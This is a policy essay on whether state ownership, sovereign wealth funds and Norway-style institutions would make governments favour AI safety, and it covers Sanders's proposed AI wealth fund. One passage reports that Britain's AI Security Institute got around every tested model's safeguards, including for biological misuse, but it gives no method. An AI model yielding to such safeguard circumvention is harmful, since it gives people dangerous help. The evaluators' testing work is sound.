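In Norway's oil industry, the state company Statoil produced oil, a ministry set policy, and a directorate provided technical expertise and regulated the companies, including Statoil. *The Limits of Institutional Design in Oil Sector Governance* credits this division of roles with reducing conflicts of interest and letting Statoil concentrate on business. Until 2004 the directorate handled both resource management and safety, but on safety it answered to the ministry responsible for labour.

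Development agencies have often wondered whether to recommend separating these functions in other countries. Thurber, Hults and Heller compared ten oil-producing countries and concluded that a country can develop its oil successfully without separating them, according to a summary by Stanford's Program on Energy and Sustainable Development, *Thurber, Hults, Heller publish "Norwegian Model" study in Energy Policy*. Separation worked where the state had capable institutions and politicians faced real competition. Leaders without serious rivals often managed well with a single body, although that arrangement might not survive a change of leader.

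The three researchers think countries with few skilled officials may do better to combine the functions until they have more people to do the work. The hardest cases are countries like Nigeria, where political competition is lively but institutions are weak. No single body can control the industry there, but separate ones are difficult to set up. Heller and Marcel's *Institutional Design in Low-Capacity Oil Hotspots* describes the main alternatives to an independent regulator, which are regulation by the ministry or by the national oil company.

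The comparison measured how well countries developed their oil, not worker deaths or oil spills. A country might run a productive industry through one powerful company and still have poor safety oversight. The finding about skilled staff probably applies to safety too, since independence is of little use to an inspector who doesn't understand the equipment.

### Why governments relaxed AI rules

In AI, officials have often explained why they loosened a rule or tried to.

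| | National assets? | Rivalry? | Cost or growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delay of AI Act duties | No | In part, as competitiveness | Yes, along with late technical standards |
| US order against state AI laws | No | Yes | Yes |
| Britain's renamed AI institute | No | In part, as threats from hostile states | Yes |
| Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Not openly | In part | No |
| US plan for scientific data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

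The EU's AI Act of 2024 required companies that sell AI for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, to meet strict duties from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed to postpone the duties to December 2027 for most such uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission said that the technical standards companies needed were late, and that simpler rules would cut costs. The EU did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, so the delay is weak evidence about its oversight of frontier AI.

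**US states.** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. He argued that American companies had to be free of cumbersome rules to beat their rivals, and that fifty sets of rules would burden start-ups. The government owned almost 10% of Intel by then, but the order did not rely on the government's investments. The order could not cancel a state law by itself, and New York's governor signed a law on the safety of frontier models later that month.

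In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers linked the change to national security and economic growth. The narrower remit still covered some of the most serious dangers.

The American company Anthropic did not allow the Pentagon to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Officials said they did not intend to break the law and that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not kept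 up with what AI surveillance could do.

When Anthropic refused to give way in February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. In March a federal judge in California suspended these measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law.

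Although the Pentagon was a customer rather than an owner, it had a stake in the company's safety rules because they limited what it could do. Officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to meet defence needs. That would have come close to treating the company's model as a national resource, much as a wartime government treats steel.

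Resource language is more common in policy on training data. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls high-quality data a "national strategic asset" and warns that adversaries have moved ahead in collecting scientific data. But the plan also says the government should protect privacy and civil liberties as it builds new datasets, so treating data as a national resource does not have to lead to looser rules. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 would make it easier to train AI on personal data, and here too the Commission stressed simplicity and competitiveness.

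How far a government loosens copyright rules for AI developers depends heavily on who else has a claim to the data. Britain at first favoured letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out, but it dropped that preference in March 2026 after musicians, writers and other artists protested. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed letting developers train on any work they had lawfully obtained as long as they paid royalties, which would make the data available quickly.

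### Stakes and strict rules together

China regulates AI heavily even though it treats data as a factor of production and has spent large sums on compute. Companies that offer chatbots to the public may have to pass a security assessment and register their models. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

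These rules protect the Communist Party as well as the public, because "harmful" material includes criticism of the political system. They largely exempt research and models that companies use only internally. China's case therefore shows that a state with a stake in AI can regulate it strictly when the state feels threatened. It is weaker evidence that such a state will look for dangers its leaders would prefer not to hear about.

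South Korea's record is more mixed. The government brought its main AI law into force in January 2026 while spending heavily on domestic models, but it promised not to impose fines for at least a year so that companies could adjust.

California has a large financial stake in AI because its income-tax receipts rise and fall with the performance of technology companies. It nevertheless passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The law also started the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for safe and equitable AI. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, partly out of concern for the industry, so the state's financial stake may have weakened the law without preventing it.

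Britain's institute has continued to publish unwelcome findings under its new name. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. Experts took ten minutes to find a way to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours to find one for another model released six months later. The institute belongs to the same department that promotes British AI, much as the American leasing and safety bureaus shared a department. But the leading models it tests are mostly foreign, so a bad result doesn't embarrass a company that ministers have funded. Publishing a critical report on a state-backed British company would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

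Public ownership of compute can help safety researchers. Britain promised its AI safety institute priority access to public AI supercomputers, which would let staff run large experiments without asking a company for chips. The American licences for the Gulf companies G42 and Humain came with security and reporting requirements, but these mainly concern who can get the chips, not whether the models trained on them are safe.

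### When an owner can be strict

Ownership can give a government more power over safety. The seabed in the Gulf belongs to the American public, and the Commission described drilling there as "a privilege to be earned, not a private right to be exercised". It proposed using the leases to make companies pay for their own regulation and prove that they could contain a spill. Similarly, a state that owns a computing cluster can make safety testing a condition of access without passing a law that covers every developer. Developers who dislike the terms can rent chips elsewhere, so this works best when chips are scarce or public compute is cheap.

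The danger is greatest when the officials who check safety gain from approving projects. The Minerals Management Service got part of its budget from the revenue it collected. The commission also wanted the industry to pay for its proposed safety agency, but a fixed inspection fee arrives whether or not the regulator approves a project. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise such agencies, reports that many scholars consider an agency's own income the most important protection for its independence. Some fear that an agency funded by fees will end up serving the companies that pay them, but the review finds relatively little evidence on this.

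Fixed terms, boards with several members, and rules against dismissing an agency's leaders without good cause are also meant to protect its independence. None of these guarantees independence in practice, and each makes the agency less accountable to voters. Agencies under career officials tend to perform better than those under political appointees, probably because the officials know the subject and the organisation.

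For AI, this suggests that a ministry which funds a national model should not supervise the people who test it. The testers' budget should not depend on the model's success, and they should be able to publish their results without the minister's permission. A minister's order would be a weak basis for this arrangement, as the American merger shows, because a later minister who wants faster development could reverse it. A small country may not have enough specialists to staff both a developer and a regulator, and it could do better to share testers with allies than to set up a separate agency without the expertise to judge the model.

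## Do sovereign wealth funds make governments patient?

Sovereign wealth funds can make a government patient about spending, but they seldom slow resource extraction, and several of the largest now pay for faster AI development. People who want a public fund for AI usually think of Norway, which has saved its oil income since 1996, but most state funds work quite differently.

Sovereign wealth funds are older than the oil industry. Texas set one up in the mid-nineteenth century to pay for schools out of land sales, and Kuwait and Kiribati followed in the 1950s with money from oil and phosphates (Zuckerman, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, 2026). IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 109 funds with $15.1 trillion between them. Some are savings funds, which invest for financial return, usually abroad, and others are strategic funds, which invest to build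 chosen industries, usually at home or with allies. About 80% of the funds in the European Union are strategic.

### How Norway saves its oil money

The Norwegian government pays its net oil income into the fund and may withdraw money each year to cover the gap between its spending and its other revenue. Under a fiscal rule from 2001, withdrawals should average about 4% of the fund's value over time, which was roughly the return politicians expected after inflation. They lowered the figure to 3% in 2017. The government can withdraw more in a recession if it withdraws less in good years. At 3%, a fund worth $2.1 trillion allows withdrawals of about $63 billion a year, or roughly $11,000 for each Norwegian.

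Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2023* explains that Norway's finance ministry writes the fund's mandate, and that the central bank, Norges Bank, is responsible for managing the fund but delegates the daily work to a separate arm. Ministers don't pick the investments. The managers must seek the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk. They may invest only abroad, so a minister can't use the fund to rescue a shipyard in her constituency, and the money doesn't push up Norwegian prices as the government's early oil spending did in the 1970s.

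Suppose a country receives a windfall of $10 billion. It can spend the money in one year, or save it and spend 3% of the fund each year. If F is the value of the fund, r its yearly return after inflation and s the share that the government spends, then after t years

F(t) = F(0) · (1 + r − s)^t

The result depends on the return:

| | Spent in the first year | Spent over 30 years | Left after 30 years |
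|---|---|---|---|
| Spent at once | $10bn | $10bn | Nothing |
| Saved, 4% return | $0.3bn | $10.4bn | $13.5bn |
| Saved, 3% return | $0.3bn | $9bn | $10bn |
| Saved, 2% return | $0.3bn | $7.8bn | $7.4bn |

The table makes saving look better than it is. At an interest rate of 3%, an income of $300 million a year forever is worth exactly $10 billion today, so at that return the saver is no richer than the spender. A poor country that needs roads and clinics may get a better return by building them than by buying American shares. The case for saving is strongest when the government can't spend the money well in a hurry, for example because it lacks engineers or because an election is coming.

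### Spending slowly, pumping quickly

A savings fund can make fast extraction more attractive. Under Hotelling's rule, oil is worth leaving in the ground only if its rent will grow faster than the money would if invested elsewhere. A government with no good use for the money may as well wait, even if it expects the rent to grow slowly. A fund lets it invest the money, which removes one of the better arguments for waiting.

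Norway was patient with its oil revenue but extracted the oil fairly quickly. It had exceeded its own production ceiling before it had a fund, and output kept rising until 2004, eight years after the first deposit.

Savings can also help a government resist pressure to hurry, because a government with savings can get through a bad year without selling more. Kuwait, which had been saving since the 1950s, was among the OPEC members that cut production most sharply in the early 1980s. But Libya made similar cuts without a comparable fund, so Kuwait's savings may not have been decisive.

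A government with savings could more easily afford to hold back an AI model or leave a data-centre contract unsigned. It might still go ahead, because a fund does not reduce its fear of a rival.

### Alaska pays its citizens

In 1969 Alaska received about $900 million from selling oil leases at Prudhoe Bay and spent it within a few years. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature can't spend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, though it rose and fell many times in between.

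The dividend gives Alaskans a reason to guard the fund. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the earnings to pay for government, and more than 80% said no. But people also guard the dividend itself, and Alaska's politicians have argued every year since 2016 over how to divide the earnings between cheques and public services. A 2018 law limits total withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value.

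Alaska's oil dividend gives residents only a tiny direct incentive to favour more drilling. An extra $1 billion in royalties would add at least $250 million to the fund, and 5% of that is $12.5 million a year. Even if the state put all of it into dividends, some 600,000 people would get about $20 each. Alaskans have much larger reasons to favour drilling, such as jobs and the absence of a state income tax.

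### Do careful governments create funds?

Norway was cautious long before it had a fund. In 1974 its politicians worried about the pace of spending, and in 1983 a commission studying the speed of oil development proposed a fund. Parliament created one in 1990, but the government had no surplus to deposit until 1996, and might never have had one if the country had been less careful in those years.

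Four IMF economists, Davis, Ossowski, Daniel and Barnett, looked for this pattern in other countries in 2001. In some countries with resource funds, government spending rose and fell less with resource income than it did in countries without them. But when they compared the same country before and after it created a fund, they could not identify any effect on spending. They concluded that governments that were already prudent tended to set up funds, and that the funds probably didn't make them so.

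Later evidence is more favourable to the funds. In a 2014 IMF working paper on 68 resource-rich countries, Sugawara found that government spending was about 13% less volatile in those with a stabilisation fund, which saves in good years to cover bad ones. He controlled for differences in institutions and fiscal rules, but these are hard to measure, so some of the 13% may still be due to the kind of government that creates a fund. Steady spending also doesn't show that a government is saving, because it can overspend by a similar amount every year.

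I would put more weight on the before-and-after comparison, because it removes whatever is permanently different about countries like Norway.

 

### How funds fail

Governments can repeal rules that require them to save. Chad passed a law in 1999 that reserved 10% of its direct oil revenue for future generations, as part of a deal in which the World Bank helped finance a pipeline. In January 2006, less than three years after the oil began to flow, Chad abolished the reserve and allowed itself to spend more of the money on security.

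An empty fund is evidence of impatience only if the government emptied it in good times or never refilled it. Nigeria's Excess Crude Account held about $20 billion at the end of 2008 and less than $4 billion by mid-2010. Oil prices had crashed in between, and stabilisation funds are meant to be spent in a crash. But when oil sold for around $100 a barrel from 2011 to 2014, the account was only partly refilled because state governors insisted on sharing out the income. By 2022 it held less than $500,000. Russia's Reserve Fund also ran out of money, in 2017, but it had served its purpose by covering budget deficits after the oil price collapsed.

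Malaysia's 1MDB was a worse failure. It was also a different kind of fund, since it had no surplus to invest and relied on borrowing. Prime Minister Najib Razak set it up in 2009 to promote development and chaired its board of advisers. According to the US justice department, officials and their associates stole more than $4.5 billion from it. In December 2025 a Malaysian court sentenced Najib, who was already in prison over a related case, to another 15 years.

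1MDB lacked nearly everything that protects Norway's fund. Its money was borrowed, its aims were vague, and the prime minister could approve deals himself. A government that borrows to invest in national AI companies would share at least the first weakness, and would have to repay its lenders on a schedule.

### The Santiago Principles

In 2008, when Western governments feared that foreign state funds might buy companies for political reasons, a group of funds agreed on 24 voluntary rules with help from the IMF. Under these rules, called the Santiago Principles, a fund should have a clear legal basis, keep its managers independent from its owner, and publish its aims. It should invest on economic and financial grounds and disclose any other considerations that influence its decisions.

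Nobody can force a fund to follow the principles. The International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, which maintains them, has 44 members, about 40% of the funds that IE University ranks. Membership is a poor guide to openness. Norway's fund publishes every share it owns and Saudi Arabia's has published its own assessment of how well it follows the principles, but neither is a member.

The principles cover whether a fund behaves like a normal investor, but not whether the companies it buys make safe products. A fund could attach safety conditions to an AI investment and still comply, provided it disclosed the policy. IE University says of recent AI and technology deals that the principles "were not written for this".

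### What happens when politicians choose

Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013), in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds*, studied 2,662 direct investments that 29 funds made between 1984 and 2007. Funds with politicians involved in their decisions were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also tended to buy into industries where prices were high compared with profits, and those prices fell over the following year. Funds with outside managers bought into cheaper industries, whose prices tended to rise.

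The funds as a group also chased trends, investing more at home when domestic share prices were high and more abroad when foreign prices were high. A patient investor would probably invest more where prices were low.

Politicians may have accepted lower returns for the sake of jobs or new industries, which share prices don't capture. Countries with weak institutions may also both let politicians choose investments and have worse ones to choose from. But social policy doesn't easily explain buying when prices peaked, since supporting the same industry would have cost less a year later.

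*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) found that when a state fund buys shares in a listed company, the share price usually rises, but by less than when a comparable private investor buys them. This gap in share price gains was larger when the fund took a seat on the board, and when a fund under strict government control bought a bigger stake. Over the next three years, the companies that state funds bought into had weaker sales growth and lower returns on their assets.

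This complicates the hope that state funds will make AI companies more careful. A fund would need a board seat and a large stake to insist on safety tests, but these seem to be what other investors fear most. Some of them may fear interference unrelated to safety, and a company that takes precautions might deserve a lower share price in the short run. The study can't separate these explanations.

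### State money in AI

IE University counts 391 direct investments by state funds between July 2024 and December 2025, in 359 separate deals worth $404 billion. Only 30 of those deals were in AI, data centres and chips, but they made up $118.5 billion, or 29%, of the total value.

These figures overstate what the funds paid, because they mostly give the size of the whole deal. When four state funds joined a $10 billion investment in the software company Databricks, the study counted all $10 billion, including the money from private investors. The consultancy Global SWF tries to count only what state investors spent. Its total for AI and digital technology in 2025 was $66 billion, according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. That total covers a shorter period than the study's figures but a broader category.

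The differences between funds are clearer than the total. The values below are for whole deals in all sectors, as IE University reports them.

| | Direct deals | Value of deals | Main AI investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | 9 | $41.5bn | OpenAI, xAI, Databricks, Stargate data centres |
| Public Investment Fund (Saudi Arabia) | 20 | $80bn | Humain, its own AI company |
| Qatar Investment Authority | 44 | $76.5bn | Anthropic, xAI, a $20bn data-centre venture |
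| GIC (Singapore) | 67 | $106bn | Anthropic, Databricks, data centres |
| Temasek (Singapore) | 71 | $40.8bn | Databricks, chip and quantum-computing firms |
| Government Pension Fund Global (Norway) | 18 | $22.7bn | None directly; it owns shares in listed companies |

Saudi Arabia's fund comes closest to the politically led funds that Bernstein and colleagues describe. The crown prince chairs it, and 11 of its 20 deals were for Saudi projects or joint ventures. It has announced partnerships with Google Cloud and the chip designer AMD through Humain, each worth about $10 billion. The fund is trying to build an industry, so it has reason to want data centres soon.

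MGX, which Abu Dhabi created in 2024, invests mostly abroad but also has a national purpose. In 2026 it helped lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic and a $122 billion investment in OpenAI, and it closed a $49 billion AI fund, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that much of the new fund's money came from outside investors, on whom the emirate had not relied before. Private funds of this kind usually have to return their investors' money within about ten years. If MGX's fund has a similar deadline, it will have less time to wait for returns than a fund that invests only the state's own savings.

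State funds tend to invest late in a company's growth. Of the 1,171 start-up investments they joined between 2020 and 2025, only 3% were in companies that later exceeded $1 billion in value, while nearly 16% were in companies that had already done so. They have invested in 62% of private companies worth more than $50 billion. IE University concludes that the view of state funds as "quiet, long-horizon allocators" needs qualification, and asks whether they are adding discipline to the AI market or helping to inflate it. The late investments have paid off so far. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's gain from Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market listing at $20 billion.

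Patient money can also speed up AI. An investor who will wait ten years for a profit lets an AI company spend more than it earns for that long, and much of that spending goes to chips. According to IE University, the largest investment rounds in AI companies no longer close without state funds. If that is right, developers without state funds would have to build more slowly, or at least find the money elsewhere.

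### Has any fund asked for safety?

No state fund is publicly known to have required safety tests as a condition of investing in an AI developer, or to have refused to invest because the developer's models were dangerous. Private contracts may include such conditions. The best-known refusal was by a developer. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors on national-security grounds. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, criticised the company for being partly owned by Abu Dhabi.

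MGX has an unusual reason to care about safety because it owns shares in competing developers. It profits whichever of them gets ahead, so its enmity, in the race model's terms, is close to zero. A serious accident at one developer could also lower the value of all its stakes. MGX could use its position to ask them all to take the same precautions, but there is no sign that it has.

Norway's fund has gone furthest in stating publicly how companies should handle AI. In August 2023 its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, set out their expectations in *Responsible artificial intelligence*. Boards should be accountable for AI and have the expertise to oversee it. Companies should be able to explain how they designed, trained and tested their systems, should put extra controls on those that pose severe risks, and should have them independently verified and regularly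 audited. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho also argue that a long-term investor with shares in thousands of companies benefits from comprehensive regulation of AI, because it bears the damage that one company does to the others.

The fund's votes are more modest than those demanding standards. Before the June 2026 annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, Norges Bank Investment Management announced that it would support two shareholder proposals on such risks, against Alphabet's advice. One asked for an outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation. The other asked for a report on customer data. Its backers wanted to know whether Google can see how governments use its cloud and AI tools and whether it would step in if they misused them, according to Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*.

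The fund opposed a proposal to make the audit committee of Alphabet's board responsible for AI risks, and another for a report on the misuse of outside data in AI training. It said Alphabet did not appear to have significant gaps in those areas. None of the proposals asked Alphabet to test its models for dangerous abilities or to delay a release.

Votes like these rarely change anything. Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. Founders hold 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, so they can defeat any proposal. But their votes don't fully explain why the audit committee proposal won only 3.7%. Even if the founders cast all their votes against it, only about 8% of the other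 votes were in favour, so other large investors didn't want it either.

### When Norway could not afford to sell

An investor that can't win a shareholder vote can still sell its shares. Under ethical guidelines dating from 2004, an independent Council on Ethics could recommend that Norway's fund exclude companies that contribute to serious abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended such exclusions while the government rewrote the rules. Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said the suspension would avoid a forced sale of shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, as The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reports.

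Stoltenberg told parliament that it was becoming hard to say when a company contributes to gross violations, according to European Pensions' *Norway’s parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*. He also said that the seven most valuable companies made up 16% of the fund's shares. If shares are about 70% of a $2.1 trillion fund, its holdings in those seven are worth roughly $235 billion. The fund would not lose this money by selling them, because it could buy other shares. But if the seven then earned five percentage points a year more than the rest, the fund would miss out on about $12 billion a year, nearly a fifth of what the government may withdraw. It would miss out on less if it sold only the three companies at issue.

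The dispute was about war, not AI safety, but it shows how a savings fund can create the conflict of interest it was supposed to prevent. Norway kept ministers away from individual investments and spent only a small share of the fund each year. But the fund grew so large that even this small share became essential. In *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Tollersrud (2026) describes the welfare state as wholly dependent on the fund's returns and asks whether the country can still afford its ethical standards.

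In October 2026 an expert committee proposed that the fund should normally try to influence a company before excluding it. The Council on Ethics would still judge the risk of serious abuses but would no longer recommend a response, according to *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (Norwegian School of Economics, 2026). Norges Bank would decide whether to try to influence the company or sell its shares. In the opinion article *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?*, Schjerva (2026) warns that the largest technology companies could end up largely shielded from exclusion. Norges Bank may well use its influence seriously, and it can keep voting as long as it holds shares. But its main task is to earn the highest return, so it would have a conflict of interest, though a milder one than that of an agency that both collects oil royalties and inspects the rigs.

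## Would a public fund for AI favour safety?

A government that owns large stakes in AI companies has a financial reason to resist safety rules, because they could lower the value of its shares. A public fund might favour safety anyway if it also owned much of the rest of the economy, or if its managers could make the companies take precautions. Few current proposals would meet either condition, because most concern who should get the money from AI rather than how carefully companies build it.

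### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It would give the government half of every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, data centres, AI chips or advanced robots. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 new ones to the government, as the think tank American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off their AI operations.

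A seven-member commission inside the Treasury would manage the shares. The president would choose its members from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would appoint company directors to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. These directors could put such goals ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

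Sanders justifies the bill by describing AI as "a public resource" that gets its value from humanity's books, songs, computer code and research, and he cites Alaska's oil dividend as a precedent. But he also wants Americans to be able to "slow it down", according to his office's press release, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The idea that AI belongs to the nation can therefore support slowing AI development as well as speeding it up.

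Roll Call (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had no official cosponsors. BillTrack50 (2026) lists no action since the bill was referred to the Senate Finance Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If it doesn't pass, it will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### What Trump and the companies have suggested

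President Trump likes the idea of a public share in AI companies but has not said how large it should be. He ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund in February 2025, but none existed by June 2026, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). In June 2026 he called a government stake in AI companies "a partnership with the American public". His commerce secretary reportedly favours a wealth fund, while his treasury secretary would put the shares into Trump Accounts, a savings scheme for children. In October, when TIME magazine asked Trump about a stake, he answered "I might", according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* by the newsletter writer Cameron (2026).

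The United States has a budget deficit, and Zuckerman notes that economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow the money for a fund. Taking shares as a tax or a gift avoids the need to borrow, which may be why recent proposals mostly call for that.

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI companies and businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open where the money should come from. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that large companies give such a fund shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. A fund that kept all these shares would own about 22% of each company after ten years and would need more than 27 years to reach Sanders's 50%.

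OpenAI calls its ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) "early and exploratory". Altman went further in July, reportedly proposing to give 5% of OpenAI to a US fund (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Proposes 5% Equity Stake* (2026)). Cameron mentions a later report that Altman had privately rejected such a plan.

Anthropic has also proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. In the bill, Sanders quotes the company as saying a fund could "shape the sector's behavior" as well as share the wealth. Cameron counts an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among AI companies' policy proposals.

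Other proposals involve cash, compute or data instead of shares. Under a "windfall clause", an AI company would promise to give away much of its profits if they became enormous. Frazier wants governments to endow independent institutions that develop AI for public purposes. A data trust would hold records, such as patients' medical histories, and decide who may use them.

| | What it would hold | What its managers would control | Status |
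|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund | Half of every large AI company | Half of the votes, and board seats | In a Senate committee |
| Trump's public share | Shares, amount unknown | Unknown | No detailed plan |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | Shares in AI companies and AI users | Not specified | Proposal |
| Altman's 5% | Shares in OpenAI | Not specified | Reported offer, now in doubt |
| Windfall clause | A claim on future profits | How to spend the money | No known signatory |
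| Frazier's endowments | Cash and compute | Which research gets support | Proposal, though the US has a compute pilot |
| Health-data trust | Records | Who may use them, and for what | UK Biobank works in a similar way |

### What a safety rule costs a government that owns shares

As an illustration, suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cut an AI company's future pre-tax profits by 5%. If those profits are worth $1 trillion today, the rule would reduce their value by $50 billion.

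If the government merely taxes the company, at the US federal rate of 21%, it loses $10.5 billion. The shareholders lose the other $39.5 billion. If the government also owns half of the shares, it bears $19.75 billion of the shareholders' loss, which brings its total to about $30 billion. With a tax rate τ and a government stake h, the government's part of a loss L is

(τ + (1 − τ) · h) · L

Now suppose the rule would spare the public $20 billion in damage, and the government weighs this only against the revenue it would lose. It would adopt the rule if it only taxed the company, but would reject it if it owned half the company.

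The half-owner may be right, since the rule costs $50 billion altogether and on these figures does more harm than good. A government that only taxes the company can ignore most of that cost because it falls on others, while a government that owns part of the company counts more of it. But a fund's stock market losses are visible the same day, whereas nobody knows exactly what an accident would cost, and it may happen after the next election or in another country. If officials underestimate the danger, a larger stake makes them more likely to act on that mistake.

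Voters could have a similar reason to oppose the rule. Sanders's office estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If new safety rules reduced the value of all the fund's companies by 5%, each person would lose about $50 a year. Most people would hardly miss it, but a politician who opposed the rules could campaign on the figure. The bill bases each year's payment on the fund's average value over twelve months, compared with five years for Alaska's fund, so a fall in AI share prices would soon reduce the payments.

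### If the fund owns everything else too

A fund that owns shares in companies across the whole economy would lose money in a serious AI accident, because the accident would hurt other companies it owns. James Hawley and Andrew Williams developed this argument in *The Rise of Fiduciary Capitalism* (2000), where they called large pension funds "universal owners". Such a fund can't escape the damage that one company does to others by selling that company's shares, since it owns the others too.

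Suppose a fund owns 2% of every listed company in the world, and these companies are worth $100 trillion in total. The safety rule costs the AI company's shareholders $39.5 billion, so the fund loses about $0.8 billion. Suppose also that without the rule there is a 10% chance of an accident that would reduce the value of all the other companies by 1%. The expected damage is about $100 billion, of which the fund would bear $2 billion. The fund should therefore support the rule. A fund that owned only AI companies should oppose it, unless the accident would also hurt those companies badly.

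By this reasoning, Sanders's fund would hold the wrong shares, because it would own only AI businesses. The requirement to split companies up would make this worse. After Google separated its AI operations, for example, the fund would own half of them but none of the advertising business that an AI accident might damage. OpenAI's proposal is better in this respect because its fund would also invest in businesses that use AI, though many of those would prefer new models to arrive quickly too.

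Even a broad fund is less universal than it used to be. Zuckerman points out that seven technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from just over a fifth in 2022. If investors expect AI companies to earn more, those companies become a larger part of any fund that tracks the market, and the fund's interests move closer to theirs.

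The argument also covers only damage that affects share prices. A model that helped somebody cause a few hundred deaths might barely move the stock market, so a fund managed only for returns would have little reason to prevent those deaths.

Like MGX, Sanders's fund would own part of several rival AI companies, so it could ask them all to run the same tests. However, the bill forbids the commission to vote in ways that coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. This ban might allow a common testing standard, but probably not an agreement to delay a dangerous type of model. American Action Forum, which sees such coordination as a threat to competition, doubts that anyone could enforce the ban, because the fund's directors at every company would pursue the same goals. For safety, the ban is a greater problem than coordination, and Congress could solve it by exempting safety measures.

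### Shares that carry little power

A government with enough votes in an AI company can insist on safety tests even if they are unprofitable, but not all shares carry useful votes. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, it set out five classes of shares, described in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The public can buy only Class A shares, which together have at most 49.9% of the votes on most matters, however many shares exist. The other 50.1% belong to a single Class F share, which the seven founders hold through a joint company. The founders can give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still keep those votes. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds the only Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Amazon, Google and other business partners hold Class N shares, which normally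 have no votes.

A government that bought every Class A share would therefore still lose any vote against the founders. It would have influence only if most of the founders could not agree, because their votes would then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Anthropic gave a public fund 5% of the company in Class N shares, the government would have a financial interest in the company's growth but almost no say in its safety.

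Sanders's bill would bypass these arrangements by requiring companies to issue new shares of every class, whatever their charters say. Read literally, it would make Anthropic create a second Class F share and a second Class T share for the government. The fund could block both the founders and the trust but could not overrule either. This veto would be useful for safety, since many precautions consist of not releasing something. But the fund could also use it against the trust, for instance if the trust wanted cautious directors and the commissioners were worried about next year's payments.

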